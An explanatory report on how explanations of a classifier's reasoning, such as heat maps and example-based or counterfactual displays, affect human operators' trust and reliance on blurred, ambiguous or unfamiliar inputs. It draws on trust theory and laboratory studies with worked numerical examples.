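# How explanations of a classifier's reasoning affect operators' trust on hard-to-classify inputs

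## What trust, reliance and a hard input mean

An AI classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, an X-ray image or a message, and returns a label from a fixed list. Where a wrong label would have serious consequences, organisations often have a person, the operator, who can accept or overrule each label. For example, an analyst is watching the feed from a surveillance camera when the classifier labels a vehicle in a dust-blurred frame "supply truck". The analyst cannot see the vehicle clearly enough to be certain, and nobody will go to check. Some systems show only the label, while others add an explanation, which is anything that shows the operator why the classifier gave that label. It could be a coloured overlay on the parts of the frame that most influenced the label, or a few similar frames from the training data.

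Does seeing those reasons change how much the operator trusts the classifier, and is the change for the better on frames like this one? On a sharp frame the analyst can check the label by looking at the truck, but on the blurred frame the analyst has little to go on besides the label and whatever comes with it. An explanation can therefore help more on the blurred frame, but it can also mislead more.

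### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. An operator who trusts a classifier expects to be able to depend on it. Researchers usually measure trust with ratings. In a typical questionnaire, from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), participants rated six statements on a seven-point scale, including "I trust the AI" and "I can depend on the AI".

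Reliance is what the operator does, and researchers measure it by counting how often the operator accepts the classifier's labels. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* has both measures side by side. Participants filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire, and the researchers also computed two percentages: how often participants reported a forbidden object when the aid reported one, and how often they passed the bag when the aid reported none. (That paper uses "compliance" for the first and keeps "reliance" for the second. Both are reliance in the wider sense.)

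Overreliance is accepting a wrong label, underreliance is rejecting a correct one, and appropriate reliance is accepting correct labels and rejecting wrong ones. An acceptance rate alone does not show whether the operator accepted the correct labels. Some researchers apply these three terms to an operator's overall acceptance rate, while others count only the cases where the operator's own first answer differed from the label.

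Discrimination measures how well an operator tells right labels from wrong ones. It is the acceptance rate for right labels minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. An operator who accepts 90% of right labels and 40% of wrong ones has a discrimination of 50 percentage points. An operator who accepts every label, rejects every label or decides by coin toss scores zero.

Trust calibration is the match between the operator's trust and the classifier's actual reliability. Lee and See added a second property, specificity, which is how closely trust follows a particular function of the machine or a particular moment rather than the machine's overall record. If a classifier is right on 95% of sharp frames and 55% of blurred ones, and three frames in four are sharp, it is right 85% of the time overall. An analyst who expects 85% accuracy on every frame has perfectly calibrated trust on average but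 is 30 points too trusting on blurred frames. An operator's trust can therefore be well calibrated overall and still be wrong on the hard inputs this report covers.

### Why a rating and an acceptance rate can part ways

Lee and See described trust as an attitude formed from beliefs about a machine. That attitude shapes an intention, which becomes behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and operators' confidence in their own ability affect these later steps. For this reason, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust "neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance". The analyst with the blurred frame may distrust the classifier and still accept "supply truck", because the analyst's own guess would be worse.

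An experiment with a chatbot shows how far trust and reliance can differ. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five reasoning questions with the chatbot and told them the correct answer after each. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. Asked at the end how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, these students averaged 2.5 out of 7. Yet 61% of them had switched to its answer in the fifth conversation. Students had been very unsure on the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that people that unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance, so a good part of the 61% may be guessing. On the fourth question, which students had answered with high confidence, only 35% of those whom the chatbot contradicted switched.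 A chatbot that argues for its answer differs from a classifier that returns a label, but how sure people were of their own answer seems to have mattered a great deal, whatever they thought of the advisor.

People's behaviour can also change while their trust ratings stay the same. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, showed people images of blue and orange squares in a 51:49 ratio and asked which colour dominated. An automated aid then gave its answer, and participants could change theirs. Over 300 images, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. The 80 people in the analysis rated their trust every ten images, and the ratings showed no significant change in either group. When the aid disagreed with them, people in the first group tended to switch to its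 answer more often over time, and people in the second group less often. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but neither trend was significant alone, so the effect on behaviour was probably modest.

Trust ratings still have some value. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.425 between people's trust in an AI system and their agreement with its verdicts, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. The less trusting participants also made more use of the underlying evidence. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed such correlations in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found them "quite low" on average, which suggests that 0.425 is higher than usual. They also found that when experimenters made an aid more reliable, trust ratings rose about twice as fast as dependence on the aid,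 the opposite of what Holland and colleagues saw.

The gap exists partly because every statement in the six-item questionnaire is about the AI as a whole, while each acceptance is about one label on one image. An operator can hold a steady opinion of a classifier and still treat its labels very differently from frame to frame.

Some findings about explanations and trust may appear to conflict only because researchers confuse trust with reliance. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI), compare two experiments on whether explanations raise trust. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, defined trust as the percentage of machine predictions that people followed, and found that heat maps and examples raised it. Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm decided on university admissions, measured trust with a survey scale,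 and found no effect. Both results can be true because Lai and Tan measured reliance, while Cheng and colleagues measured trust.

### Three ways for an input to be hard

A hard input is one that the operator, the classifier or both often get wrong. It may be hard because it is degraded, ambiguous or unfamiliar, and these causes call for different remedies.

A degraded input is missing information. The dusty frame is one example, and Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) used another in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, handwritten digits with missing strokes. A better picture, if available, would solve the problem. An ambiguous input is complete but fits two classes. Cau and colleagues show a digit that could be a four or a nine, with no strong evidence for either. Only context could help here, such as knowing that the digit belongs to a postcode, because a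 sharper scan would show the same shape. An unfamiliar input is unlike anything in the training data, though it may be perfectly clear. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, imagine a vehicle in a camouflage pattern that the enemy has only just introduced.

Statisticians also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data themselves, so more training examples will not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more examples will reduce it. The four-or-nine digit is a clear case of aleatoric uncertainty, and the new camouflage is a clear case of epistemic. Degraded inputs are harder to place. Cau and colleagues count noise in the data as aleatoric, while Tomsett and colleagues give a noisy image as an example of high epistemic uncertainty, because it looks different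 from the training images. Both can be right, depending on the classifier's training data. If engineers trained it on thousands of dusty frames, the remaining uncertainty comes from the detail that the dust hid. If they trained it only on sharp frames, the dust is also unfamiliar, which adds epistemic uncertainty.

The distinction matters to an operator because an ordinary classifier has no "none of these" option. It must divide its probability among the classes on its list, so it can assign 95% to "supply truck" for a vehicle whose type isn't on the list.

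An input can also be hard for people but easy for the classifier, or vice versa. Cau and colleagues measured the two kinds of difficulty separately. For people, they used the number who labelled an image correctly. For the classifier, they estimated epistemic uncertainty by running the network many times, with a different random part switched off each time, and measuring how much its answers varied. They used these scores to choose digits that were hard only for people, hard only for the network, or hard for both, and showed them to 659 participants.

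What an explanation could do depends on which of these cases the operator faces. In another scenario from Tomsett and colleagues, the classifier has learned to tell vehicle types apart by their camouflage. The analyst knows that the enemy paints any pattern on any vehicle, sees from the explanation that the classifier relied on the paint, and concludes that the label may well be wrong. That input was hard only for the classifier, and the analyst knew enough to judge the classifier's reason. With the dusty frame, the analyst may lack that knowledge and has no obvious way to tell from an overlay on a brown smudge whether the reason is good. Finding out whether the label is right then takes a lot of time and effort, with or without an explanation.

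Difficulty can raise or lower people's reliance on an aid. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people who find a task hard may rely more on the aid, even when they would judge better alone, but the aid also errs more often on harder tasks, and errors that people notice can lower their trust in it.

### Explanations and confidence displays

A confidence display is a number, colour or chart that shows how certain the classifier is about its label. The usual figure is the probability the classifier assigns to that label; a more elaborate one is calculated from how much the output varies over repeated runs. Neither gives a reason for the label, so a confidence figure alone is not an explanation. The four common kinds of explanation all give some information about why the classifier chose the label, but most give little about its certainty.

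A heat map is an overlay that marks the regions of an image that most influenced the label. Cau and colleagues note that most methods use gradients. The software calculates how much the score for "supply truck" would change with a small change at each point of the image, or of the network's internal map of it, and colours the sensitive regions. Other methods work without access to the classifier's internals. They hide patches of the image one at a time and record how far the score drops. Software commonly rescales the colours so that the strongest region is always bright red, so a label with 51% confidence and one with 99% can have equally vivid maps.

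An example-based explanation shows the operator the training cases most similar to the new input, along with their labels. The software usually finds these cases by comparing the network's internal representations rather than the raw pixels. If it shows five cases and all are supply trucks, they support classifying the input as a supply truck. If two of the five are rocket launchers, the operator can also see that the classification is uncertain, but not by how much. The search always returns the nearest cases, however different they are from the input, so the operator sees examples even when the vehicle is unfamiliar.

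A counterfactual explanation shows what change to the input would have changed the label. The software looks for the smallest such change, usually while keeping the altered image realistic, and presents the result as a picture or a sentence, such as "with a longer cargo bed, this would have been labeled a rocket launcher." A tiny change suggests that the classifier was close to choosing another label. The operator has to infer this from the explanation, whereas a confidence display would show it directly.

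Written explanations give the reasons for a label in sentences. Older systems filled in templates with the classifier's most influential features or used a second network trained on reasons people wrote. Current models that handle both images and text can produce the label and the reason together. The text may mention doubt, but it can be as fluent for a wrong label as for a right one. The stated reason also may not be the one that produced the label.

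Tomsett and colleagues argue that operators need explanations and confidence displays together, and they use the unfamiliar vehicle as their example. When an input is far from anything in the training data, the classifier's internal representation of it means little, so an explanation based on that representation may be confusing or empty. A display of high epistemic uncertainty would at least warn the operator to disregard the label. The scenario is invented, and the paper includes no test with operators.

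### When more acceptance means fewer good decisions

An operator makes a good decision by accepting a right label or rejecting a wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator accepts 70% of the classifier's right labels and 50% of its wrong ones without explanations. With explanations, the operator accepts 80% of the right labels and 70% of the wrong ones. The explanations have made the operator more likely to accept both kinds of label, but the increase is larger for wrong labels.

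| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong labels accepted | 50% | 70% |
| Discrimination | 20 points | 10 points |
| Good decisions per 100 inputs, classifier right on 75 | 65 | 67.5 |
| Good decisions per 100 inputs, classifier right on 50 | 60 | 55 |

When the classifier labels 75 of 100 inputs correctly, an operator without explanations accepts 52.5 of the right labels and rejects 12.5 of the 25 wrong ones, making 65 good decisions. With explanations, the operator accepts 60 right labels and rejects 7.5 wrong ones, making 67.5 good decisions. On 100 hard inputs, where the classifier is right only half the time, the operator accepts 35 right labels and rejects 25 wrong ones without explanations, compared with 40 and 15 with them. The same change in behaviour therefore reduces good decisions on hard inputs from 60 to 55, although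 discrimination halves in both settings.

Schoeffer and colleagues explain the split by calculating the score of a "blind" operator, who accepts a given share of labels but cannot tell right ones from wrong ones. At 75% classifier accuracy, the blind operator would make 57.5 good decisions out of 100 at the first overall acceptance rate (65%) and 63.75 at the second (77.5%). Accepting more labels therefore adds 6.25 good decisions by itself, but the real operator's lead over the blind one shrinks from 7.5 to 3.75, so the net gain is 2.5. Accepting every label would have produced 75 good decisions, more than the real operator made at either rate. The framework covers only classifiers that beat chance, so the hard inputs, where the classifier is at chance, fall just outside it, but the same calculation still works. The blind operator makes 50 good decisions there at any acceptance rate, so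 accepting more labels adds nothing and only the real operator's loss of discrimination changes the score.

For this operator, explanations increase the number of good decisions if the classifier is right on more than two thirds of inputs, and reduce it if the classifier is right on fewer. Real operators may accept labels at different rates on hard inputs than on easy ones, so experiments have to measure both rates.

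Accuracy alone can hide even larger differences. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a hypothetical operator who accepts half the labels of a classifier that is right 70% of the time, and who decides correctly in 50% of cases. Two kinds of explanation each raise the operator's accuracy to 60%. With the first, the operator accepts only 30% of labels, all of them correct. With the second, the operator accepts 90% of labels, including every wrong one.

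Averaging over easy and hard inputs hides the damage in the same way. If the classifier is right 75% of the time on 90 easy frames and 50% of the time on 10 hard ones, the operator in the table makes 1.75 more good decisions across all 100 frames with explanations than without. But on the 10 hard frames, explanations reduce the number of good decisions from 6 to 5.5.

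## What theory predicts

Theories of trust and of mental effort suggest that explanations will change how operators behave, but they differ on whether the effect on hard inputs is good or bad.

### Reasons as a basis for trust

Lee and See argue that trust matters most when a person cannot fully understand a machine or work through every option. An analyst cannot trace a label through millions of network weights, so they have to rely partly on trust. Lee and See say this trust rests on three kinds of information. Performance is what the machine does, including its past record. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. The analyst might know that the classifier is right on 85% of frames (performance), that the wheels and cargo bed influenced this label (process), and that engineers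 built it for daylight footage of roads (purpose).

Explanations mostly provide process information. Lee and See expect operators to trust a machine if they can understand its methods and those methods seem able to do the job in the current situation. Understanding alone isn't enough, because an analyst who understands that the classifier goes by paint colour will trust it less.

Process information also lets people estimate performance where they have no record of it, which is probably the best theoretical argument for explanations on unfamiliar inputs. The classifier's 85% record comes from other frames, so an analyst who meets a new kind of vehicle can only ask whether the classifier's way of telling vehicles apart should still work. Knowing how a machine fails can also help. In experiments that Lee and See reviewed, a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large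 but constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. An analyst who learns that dust makes the classifier confuse two types of truck could doubt it on dusty frames and still trust it on others.

Lee and See argue that besides analysis, people form trust by judging a machine by the category it seems to belong to and by responding to it emotionally. They think emotion influences analysis more than the reverse. In studies they cite, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures, and more realistic images increased both trust in an aid that pointed out targets and reliance on it. A vivid heat map might raise trust in the same way, whether or not it gives the operator useful information. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". They recommend showing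 a machine's intermediate results in a form operators can understand, and showing how its past performance varied with the situation.

In their account, bad weather or other changes in the environment can make the machine less capable. Difficulty can also lower operators' confidence in their own ability, which makes them more inclined to hand a task to automation. In one study of a navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way, than in an unfamiliar one. The dusty frame resembles the unfamiliar city because the analyst has little basis for classifying it without the classifier.

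Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed about a decade of experiments on automation and divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a general tendency to trust automation, which, according to *Trust in automated vehicles*, varies with age, gender, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) lists task difficulty, workload and risk among its causes, along with the person's self-confidence, expertise and mood. Learned trust comes from knowledge of a particular system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes its division into initial learned trust, which people have before they use the system, and dynamic learned trust, which they form while using it.

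Understanding the classifier's reasons mainly affects learned trust. A briefing on how the classifier works would shape an analyst's initial trust, while an overlay on each frame would shape dynamic trust. Difficulty affects situational trust, so it can change how much operators trust a label even if they have learned nothing new about the classifier. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites evidence that trust rises as tasks get harder, but says it is still unknown whether high trust under a heavy task load leads to overreliance.

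The three layers sort causes but do not show how those causes combine. An explanation may make the analyst more sceptical on the same frame where difficulty makes the analyst more inclined to trust. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, list transparency about a system's decision logic among the factors that foster trust, alongside familiarity, predictability and reliability. If transparency raises trust on every input, it will do harm on the inputs where the classifier is often wrong.

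### Accepting, checking or working alone

An explanation can expose a wrong label only if the operator makes the effort to examine it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is partly a choice, whereas many researchers had attributed it to biases that people can hardly avoid, such as anchoring on the first answer they see. For example, people seldom send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss, because a mistake would matter and they can check the suggestion in seconds.

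One account uses a cost-benefit model from behavioural economics. A person can accept the AI's answer, do the task alone, or check the AI's answer, using an explanation if there is one. Each strategy has benefits, such as pay or professional pride, and costs, such as time and mental effort. People weigh these, often unconsciously, and choose the strategy that seems best on balance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator gains 10 points for a correct decision and loses points for effort. The value of a strategy is then 10 times its chance of success, minus the points lost to effort.

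| Strategy | Chance of a correct decision | Cost of effort | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the label | 70% | 0 | 7 |
| Do the task alone | 80% | 4 | 4 |
| Check with a clear explanation | 90% | 1 | 8 |
| Check with a hard-to-follow explanation | 90% | 3 | 6 |

Without an explanation, the operator does best to accept every label, including the 30 in 100 that are wrong. With a clear explanation, checking is the best choice because it is worth 8 points, against 7 for accepting every label. If the explanation is hard to follow, checking is worth only 6 points, so the operator goes back to accepting every label. Checking would still be right 90% of the time, but the added accuracy would not justify the effort.

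Checking is 20 percentage points more accurate than accepting. When the reward is 10 points, this adds 2 points on average, so checking is worthwhile only if the effort is equivalent to losing less than 2 points. Raising the reward to 20 doubles the gain to 4 points, which makes even the hard-to-follow explanation worth using. Where a wrong label harms the organisation far more than the operator, an operator offered 10 points may sensibly accept everything, even though the extra effort would be worthwhile for the organisation.

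Vasconcelos and colleagues predict that overreliance will fall as explanations become easier to understand and as the reward for a correct answer rises. They also predict that explanations will reduce overreliance more on harder tasks. An explanation saves people almost no effort on an easy task because they can readily find the answer themselves. As the task gets harder, working alone takes more effort, and people without an explanation accept the system's answer instead. A clear explanation lets them check that answer with little effort. The researchers' maze experiments largely supported these predictions.

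Under the model, many earlier experiments may have found no benefit because the explanations didn't save any work. For example, if an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and explains its estimate with a figure for each ingredient, checking all those figures takes about as much effort as estimating the meal's calories directly.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep differences in trust out of their experiments and left its effects to future work. But trust affects the calculation, because the 70% in the table is the accuracy the operator expects from the classifier. Too much trust on hard inputs can cancel the benefit of a good explanation. Suppose the classifier is right on 70% of hard inputs, but the operator expects its overall accuracy of 85%. Accepting its answer then seems to be worth 8.5 points, more than checking it with the clear explanation, so the operator ignores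 an explanation that would have been worth reading.

The clear explanation in the table also has to be informative. If reading an overlay on a blurred frame takes away only 1 point but raises the chance of a correct decision from 70% to 75%, checking is worth 6.5 points, and accepting the label is still better. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed their simulated explanations to avoid this problem. The maze explanation showed an accurate route when the AI was right and a route through a wall when it was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their model may not apply to tasks without a clear correct answer, or to overlays that mark influential patches of an image. Both caveats apply to an analyst reading a heat map on an ambiguous frame.

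### Whether the operator can verify the answer

Fok and Weld's central claim in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) is that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them check whether the AI's answer is correct. By "helps" they mean that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. An explanation could reduce overreliance without achieving this.

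Fok and Weld use a maze to illustrate an explanation that makes an AI's answer easy to check. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way through and draws the route. Finding a route from scratch may mean exploring every passage, but checking the drawn one only means following the line and looking for walls. They compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. They expect even a drawing of 90% of the route to be useful, because it leaves little to search.

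Even here, the operator can use the explanation only to confirm that the maze has a way through, by checking that the route is unbroken. If the route crosses a wall, the operator learns that the reason is bad but still has to solve the maze, because another route may exist.

Small changes to the question can also make the same kind of explanation useless. If the maze has three exits and the AI has to name the nearest, a route to one exit does not show that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest route to each exit would solve the problem. That seems too optimistic, since the operator would still have to trust that no shorter routes exist, but it would let the operator compare the three routes. Most heat maps, like the single route, leave out the case for the alternatives.

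Suppose a handwritten digit could be a four or a nine. The classifier labels it "nine," and the heat map highlights the top of the digit, where a nine is closed and a four is often open. A person would look there too, but would find the same half-closed stroke that made the digit ambiguous. The heat map therefore doesn't help the operator tell whether the label is right.

A classifier can make a mistake for a reason that seems good, which Fok and Weld call "plausible but wrong." They also describe the reverse, a correct label with a bad reason. If the heat map for a handwritten nine highlights a smudge in the corner, the operator may reject the correct label. An operator who avoids this mistake still has to read the digit unaided, so the explanation saves no work.

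Heat maps can reveal a serious flaw. If a classifier detects lung cancer and the overlay marks something outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to be suspicious. The same is true in the camouflage example, because the analyst knows that paint is a poor guide to vehicle type. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, since most mistakes do not come with an obviously absurd reason. Verification also depends on what the operator knows, because an overlay outside the lung is a warning only to someone who can recognise the edge of the lung.

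In this theory, the combination of task and explanation matters more than the type of explanation. A highlighted sentence can settle where Albert Einstein was born if it comes from a trusted source and names the town. In a film review, highlighting might pick out the praise in the opening lines and support the label "positive", even though the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible.

Fok and Weld supported their argument with results for 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. They judged that explanations allowed verification in five of the tasks, and in all five, people and AI together outperformed either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people did as well when given only the AI's answers and confidence scores. These results fit the theory, but Fok and Weld devised it to explain results they already had, so this isn't an independent test.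 Four of the five verifiable tasks involved answering questions and the fifth involved solving mazes, and none involved recognising something in a photograph.

The theory also covers only single decisions. Fok and Weld grant that explanations which accurately reflect a model's workings may help people learn its strengths and weaknesses over time. Lee and See hope for something similar from process information. An operator could learn from many overlays that the classifier does badly in dust, and then doubt its labels on dusty frames even without being able to verify them. Experienced photographers similarly override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it tends to be wrong there, without needing an explanation of the particular exposure.

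For some ambiguous inputs, this sort of general knowledge is the most an operator can have. Two people might write identical scrawls, one meaning a four and the other a nine, and the classifier would label both "nine". Appropriate reliance, in its usual sense, means accepting the correct label and rejecting the other, but the operator cannot tell from the images which is which. Fok and Weld suggest a definition based on expectations instead, under which an operator relies appropriately by accepting a label when the classifier is more likely than the operator to be right. An explanation could help the operator make that comparison, even though it could not distinguish the two scrawls.

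### Rival predictions for hard inputs

The cost-benefit model suggests that explanations will raise discrimination, and more so on hard inputs than on easy ones. Classifying hard inputs alone takes a lot of effort, so operators without explanations will accept many labels unchecked. A reason they can check easily should help them catch mistakes they would otherwise miss.

By itself, the verifiability argument implies only that explanations will be useless when operators cannot check the reasons. Explanations become harmful if operators trust a label more because it comes with a reason, and there are grounds to expect this. Lee and See's work suggests that vivid images raise trust, and Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which uninformative explanations raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones. *Research on factors affecting trust formation of generative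 AI agents* proposes that when a task is complex and checking seems to take a lot of effort, people will give more weight to how explainable an AI appears when they judge its reliability. If a frame is too blurred to check, a convincing overlay could lead operators to accept a wrong label. Explanations should then increase acceptance of wrong labels most on hard inputs, and operators' discrimination between right and wrong labels should stay the same or fall.

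Both predictions could be correct for different inputs, because a large maze and a dusty frame are hard in different ways. The maze takes a lot of work, but every wall is visible and a patient person could solve it. The dust has removed details that an operator can't recover by studying the frame longer. For frames like that, the pessimistic prediction seems more plausible, except when the overlay reveals an obvious mistake, such as a label that depended on the sky.

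## Laboratory studies of operators checking automatic recognition

Long before today's image classifiers existed, psychologists were studying people who check an automatic aid's answers. In many early experiments, researchers decided in advance how often the aid would be right. Such experiments can show how people respond to labels and reasons, but not whether a real classifier's reasons are good.

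### Telling operators why an aid makes mistakes

Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, describe a task in which students searched for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of Fort Sill, a US army base. Each of about 200 slides stayed on the screen for three quarters of a second. About half showed a soldier, sometimes in plain view and sometimes hard to find. The researchers told the students that a computer routine, the "contrast detector", scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a person. It then displayed "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. The detector was right 60% of the time for some students, and 75% or 90% for others.

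Students could take as long as they wanted to answer, but the photograph had disappeared by then. They could not look again to check the detector's answer, so even a fairly visible soldier was harder to confirm than in a photograph that stayed on the screen.

When the detector gave its answer first, students' error rate was 27% on slides where it was wrong and 13% on slides where it was right. The researchers calculated these rates from students' confidence ratings as well as their answers, so the rates aren't simple counts of mistakes. Students were therefore more likely to follow the detector when it was wrong than to ignore it when it was right, whether it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time.

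In other experiments with the same slides, students answered first and saw the detector's answer afterwards. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count on ten randomly chosen slides, with each correct answer earning them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Before choosing, some learned how many errors they and the detector had made. Even among those who learned that the detector had done far better, 81% chose their own answers. In one of the experiments, nearly a quarter of participants said they chose their own answers because they trusted the detector less than themselves.

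Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the contrast to timing. In their view, people who see an aid's answer before making up their minds tend to use it as a shortcut. That may be right, but the error rates also concern individual slides, while the coupon choice is a single judgment of the detector's whole record. A student could follow the detector on a slide they had barely seen and still refuse to stake any coupons on the detector.

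Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) introduced explanations to this line of work in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, which reports three studies with the same kind of task. Students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

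The psychologist Randall Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, describes one explanation from the same research group for why a few errors do so much damage. According to this "perfect automation schema", people expect a machine to perform perfectly, so its errors stand out in their memory and they underestimate how reliable it is. Giving a reason for the errors could prevent this by making them expected. For example, if students hear that a patch of shade can produce the same contrast as a person, they could see a false alarm on a shady slide as a known limitation rather than a sign that the detector is broken.

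In principle, students could use the same reason to decide which labels to reject, by doubting the word "present" whenever they had noticed shade. But it is hard to notice much in three quarters of a second. If students could not tell which slides the detector had got wrong, the reason would have made those mistakes seem excusable without helping anyone find them. Trust would then rise for good and bad aids alike, as the researchers observed. The studies did not test this interpretation, though it fits Lee and See's observation that people keep relying on faulty automation when they know about the fault beforehand.

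The explanation reduced unwarranted distrust of a reliable aid but encouraged overreliance on an unreliable one. The same explanation could have both effects with a classifier that does well on sharp frames and badly on dusty ones. The explanation given to the students also differed from a heat map because it concerned the aid's errors in general, so it was more like a briefing before a shift than an overlay on each image.

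### Noisy images and an aid's reputation

Spain argues that when operators cannot interpret the raw data themselves, whether they follow an aid is likely to depend on their preconceptions about what it can do.

Spain tested this with students at Old Dominion University in Virginia, who played military inspectors searching simulated radar images. Enemy tanks, vehicles and soldiers faced left, while friendly ones faced right. Each image appeared for one second and contained random noise, with twice as much noise in one half of the experiment as in the other.

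After most images, an aid reported that a target could be present and gave its confidence as 25%, 50% or 75%. These figures were accurate, so three in four images rated 75% contained a target. Students learned after each answer whether they had been right. They all used the same aid but had read different descriptions of it. Some had read that it was an expert system from the country's top military research firm and that US forces were already using it. Others had read that it came from a small technical college and that its algorithms were relatively ineffective.

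The extra noise made the task close to impossible. Spain measured how well students distinguished images with targets from images without them, using a score where zero means guessing. Average scores at the three confidence levels ranged from 0.45 to 0.79 on the clearer images and from −0.10 to 0.06 on the noisier ones.

Students rated their trust in each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and their ratings were slightly lower on the noisier images (2.63) than on the clearer ones (2.78). Even so, students with the "expert" aid reported more targets on the noisier images when the aid's confidence was 50% or 75%. With the "novice" aid, Spain found no significant interaction between noise and confidence. A good reputation thus seems to have influenced students more when the images were noisier, although part of the effect could be a general readiness to report targets in noisy images, since the aid never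 indicated that a target was absent.

Reputation also mattered across the whole experiment. Students gave the "expert" aid an average trust rating of 2.92 and the "novice" aid 2.50. They reported a target on 58% of aided images with the "expert" aid and 52% with the "novice" aid, and those with the "expert" aid were also more prone to false alarms. A company's name and a list of users don't explain why an aid gave a particular answer, so these results aren't evidence about explanations. They do suggest that when people cannot read an image, they give weight to whatever else makes the label seem credible. A convincing overlay might work in the same way.

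Students also had trouble using the confidence figures. A figure of 25% is as informative as one of 75%, because an inspector who reports no target at 25% will be right three times in four. Yet students gave the diagnosis an average trust rating of 2.49 at 25% and 3.07 at 75%. Spain concludes that they relied on a rough impression instead of working out what the figures implied, so their trust was too low when the aid's confidence was low.

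The students' answers show a related problem. The share of images on which they reported a target roughly matched the confidence figure on the screen, at 36% for 25% confidence, 54% for 50% and 75% for 75%. Matching the figure this way wastes information when the image itself is no help. At 75% confidence, an inspector who always reports a target is right 75% of the time, while one who reports a target on a random 75% of images is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). The students' percentages cover both noise levels, and they had some reason to depart from the aid on the clearer images but almost none on the noisier ones.

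### Clear and blurred photographs

*Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, by Ingram, Moreton and colleagues, came closer to the situation of an operator using a real classifier. In this 2021 experiment, 74 people, mostly university students, checked the labels that AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, gave to 160 photographs of animals, vehicles, food, household objects and natural scenes. The researchers cropped and blurred half of the photographs, and chose the set so that half the labels were right among both the clear and the unclear images.

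Participants rated how familiar each photograph's contents were before the label appeared. They then rated how accurate the label was and how much they trusted the classifier, each on a slider from 0 to 100. Finally, they kept the label or replaced it with their own. Participants who thought a label was wrong but couldn't suggest a better one could write "No" or "Don't Know", which also counted as a rejection.

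| Photograph and label | Mean trust | Labels accepted | Familiarity | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, right | 72 | 87% | 93 | 13 |
| Unclear, right | 51 | 60% | 41 | 18 |
| Unclear, wrong | 36 | 31% | 30 | 20 |
| Clear, wrong | 24 | 7% | 92 | 20 |

Discrimination was 80 percentage points on the clear photographs and 29 on the unclear ones. Participants made about 90 good decisions per 100 clear photographs and 64 or 65 per 100 unclear ones. They still did better than the classifier alone, which would have scored 50 in both cases.

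Averaged over right and wrong labels, participants accepted 47% on clear photographs and 46% on unclear ones, a difference that was not significant. However, they were worse at choosing which labels to accept on unclear photographs. In an earlier experiment with an automated letter-detection aid, which Ingram and colleagues cite, people accepted more advice when the task was harder. The classifier's poor record may explain why the results differ, since people who keep seeing obvious mistakes on clear images have little reason to defer to the same classifier on blurred ones.

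On unclear images, participants rejected 40% of the right labels and accepted 31% of the wrong ones, so underreliance was at least as common as overreliance. With a classifier that is right half the time, the two mistakes lead to similar numbers of errors. With a better classifier, rejecting right labels would account for many more of the errors. If the classifier were right on more than about 63% of unclear images and people kept the same acceptance rates, they would make fewer errors by accepting every label. People would probably accept more labels from a better classifier, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it does show that an explanation that only made operators more sceptical of blurred images could leave them worse off.

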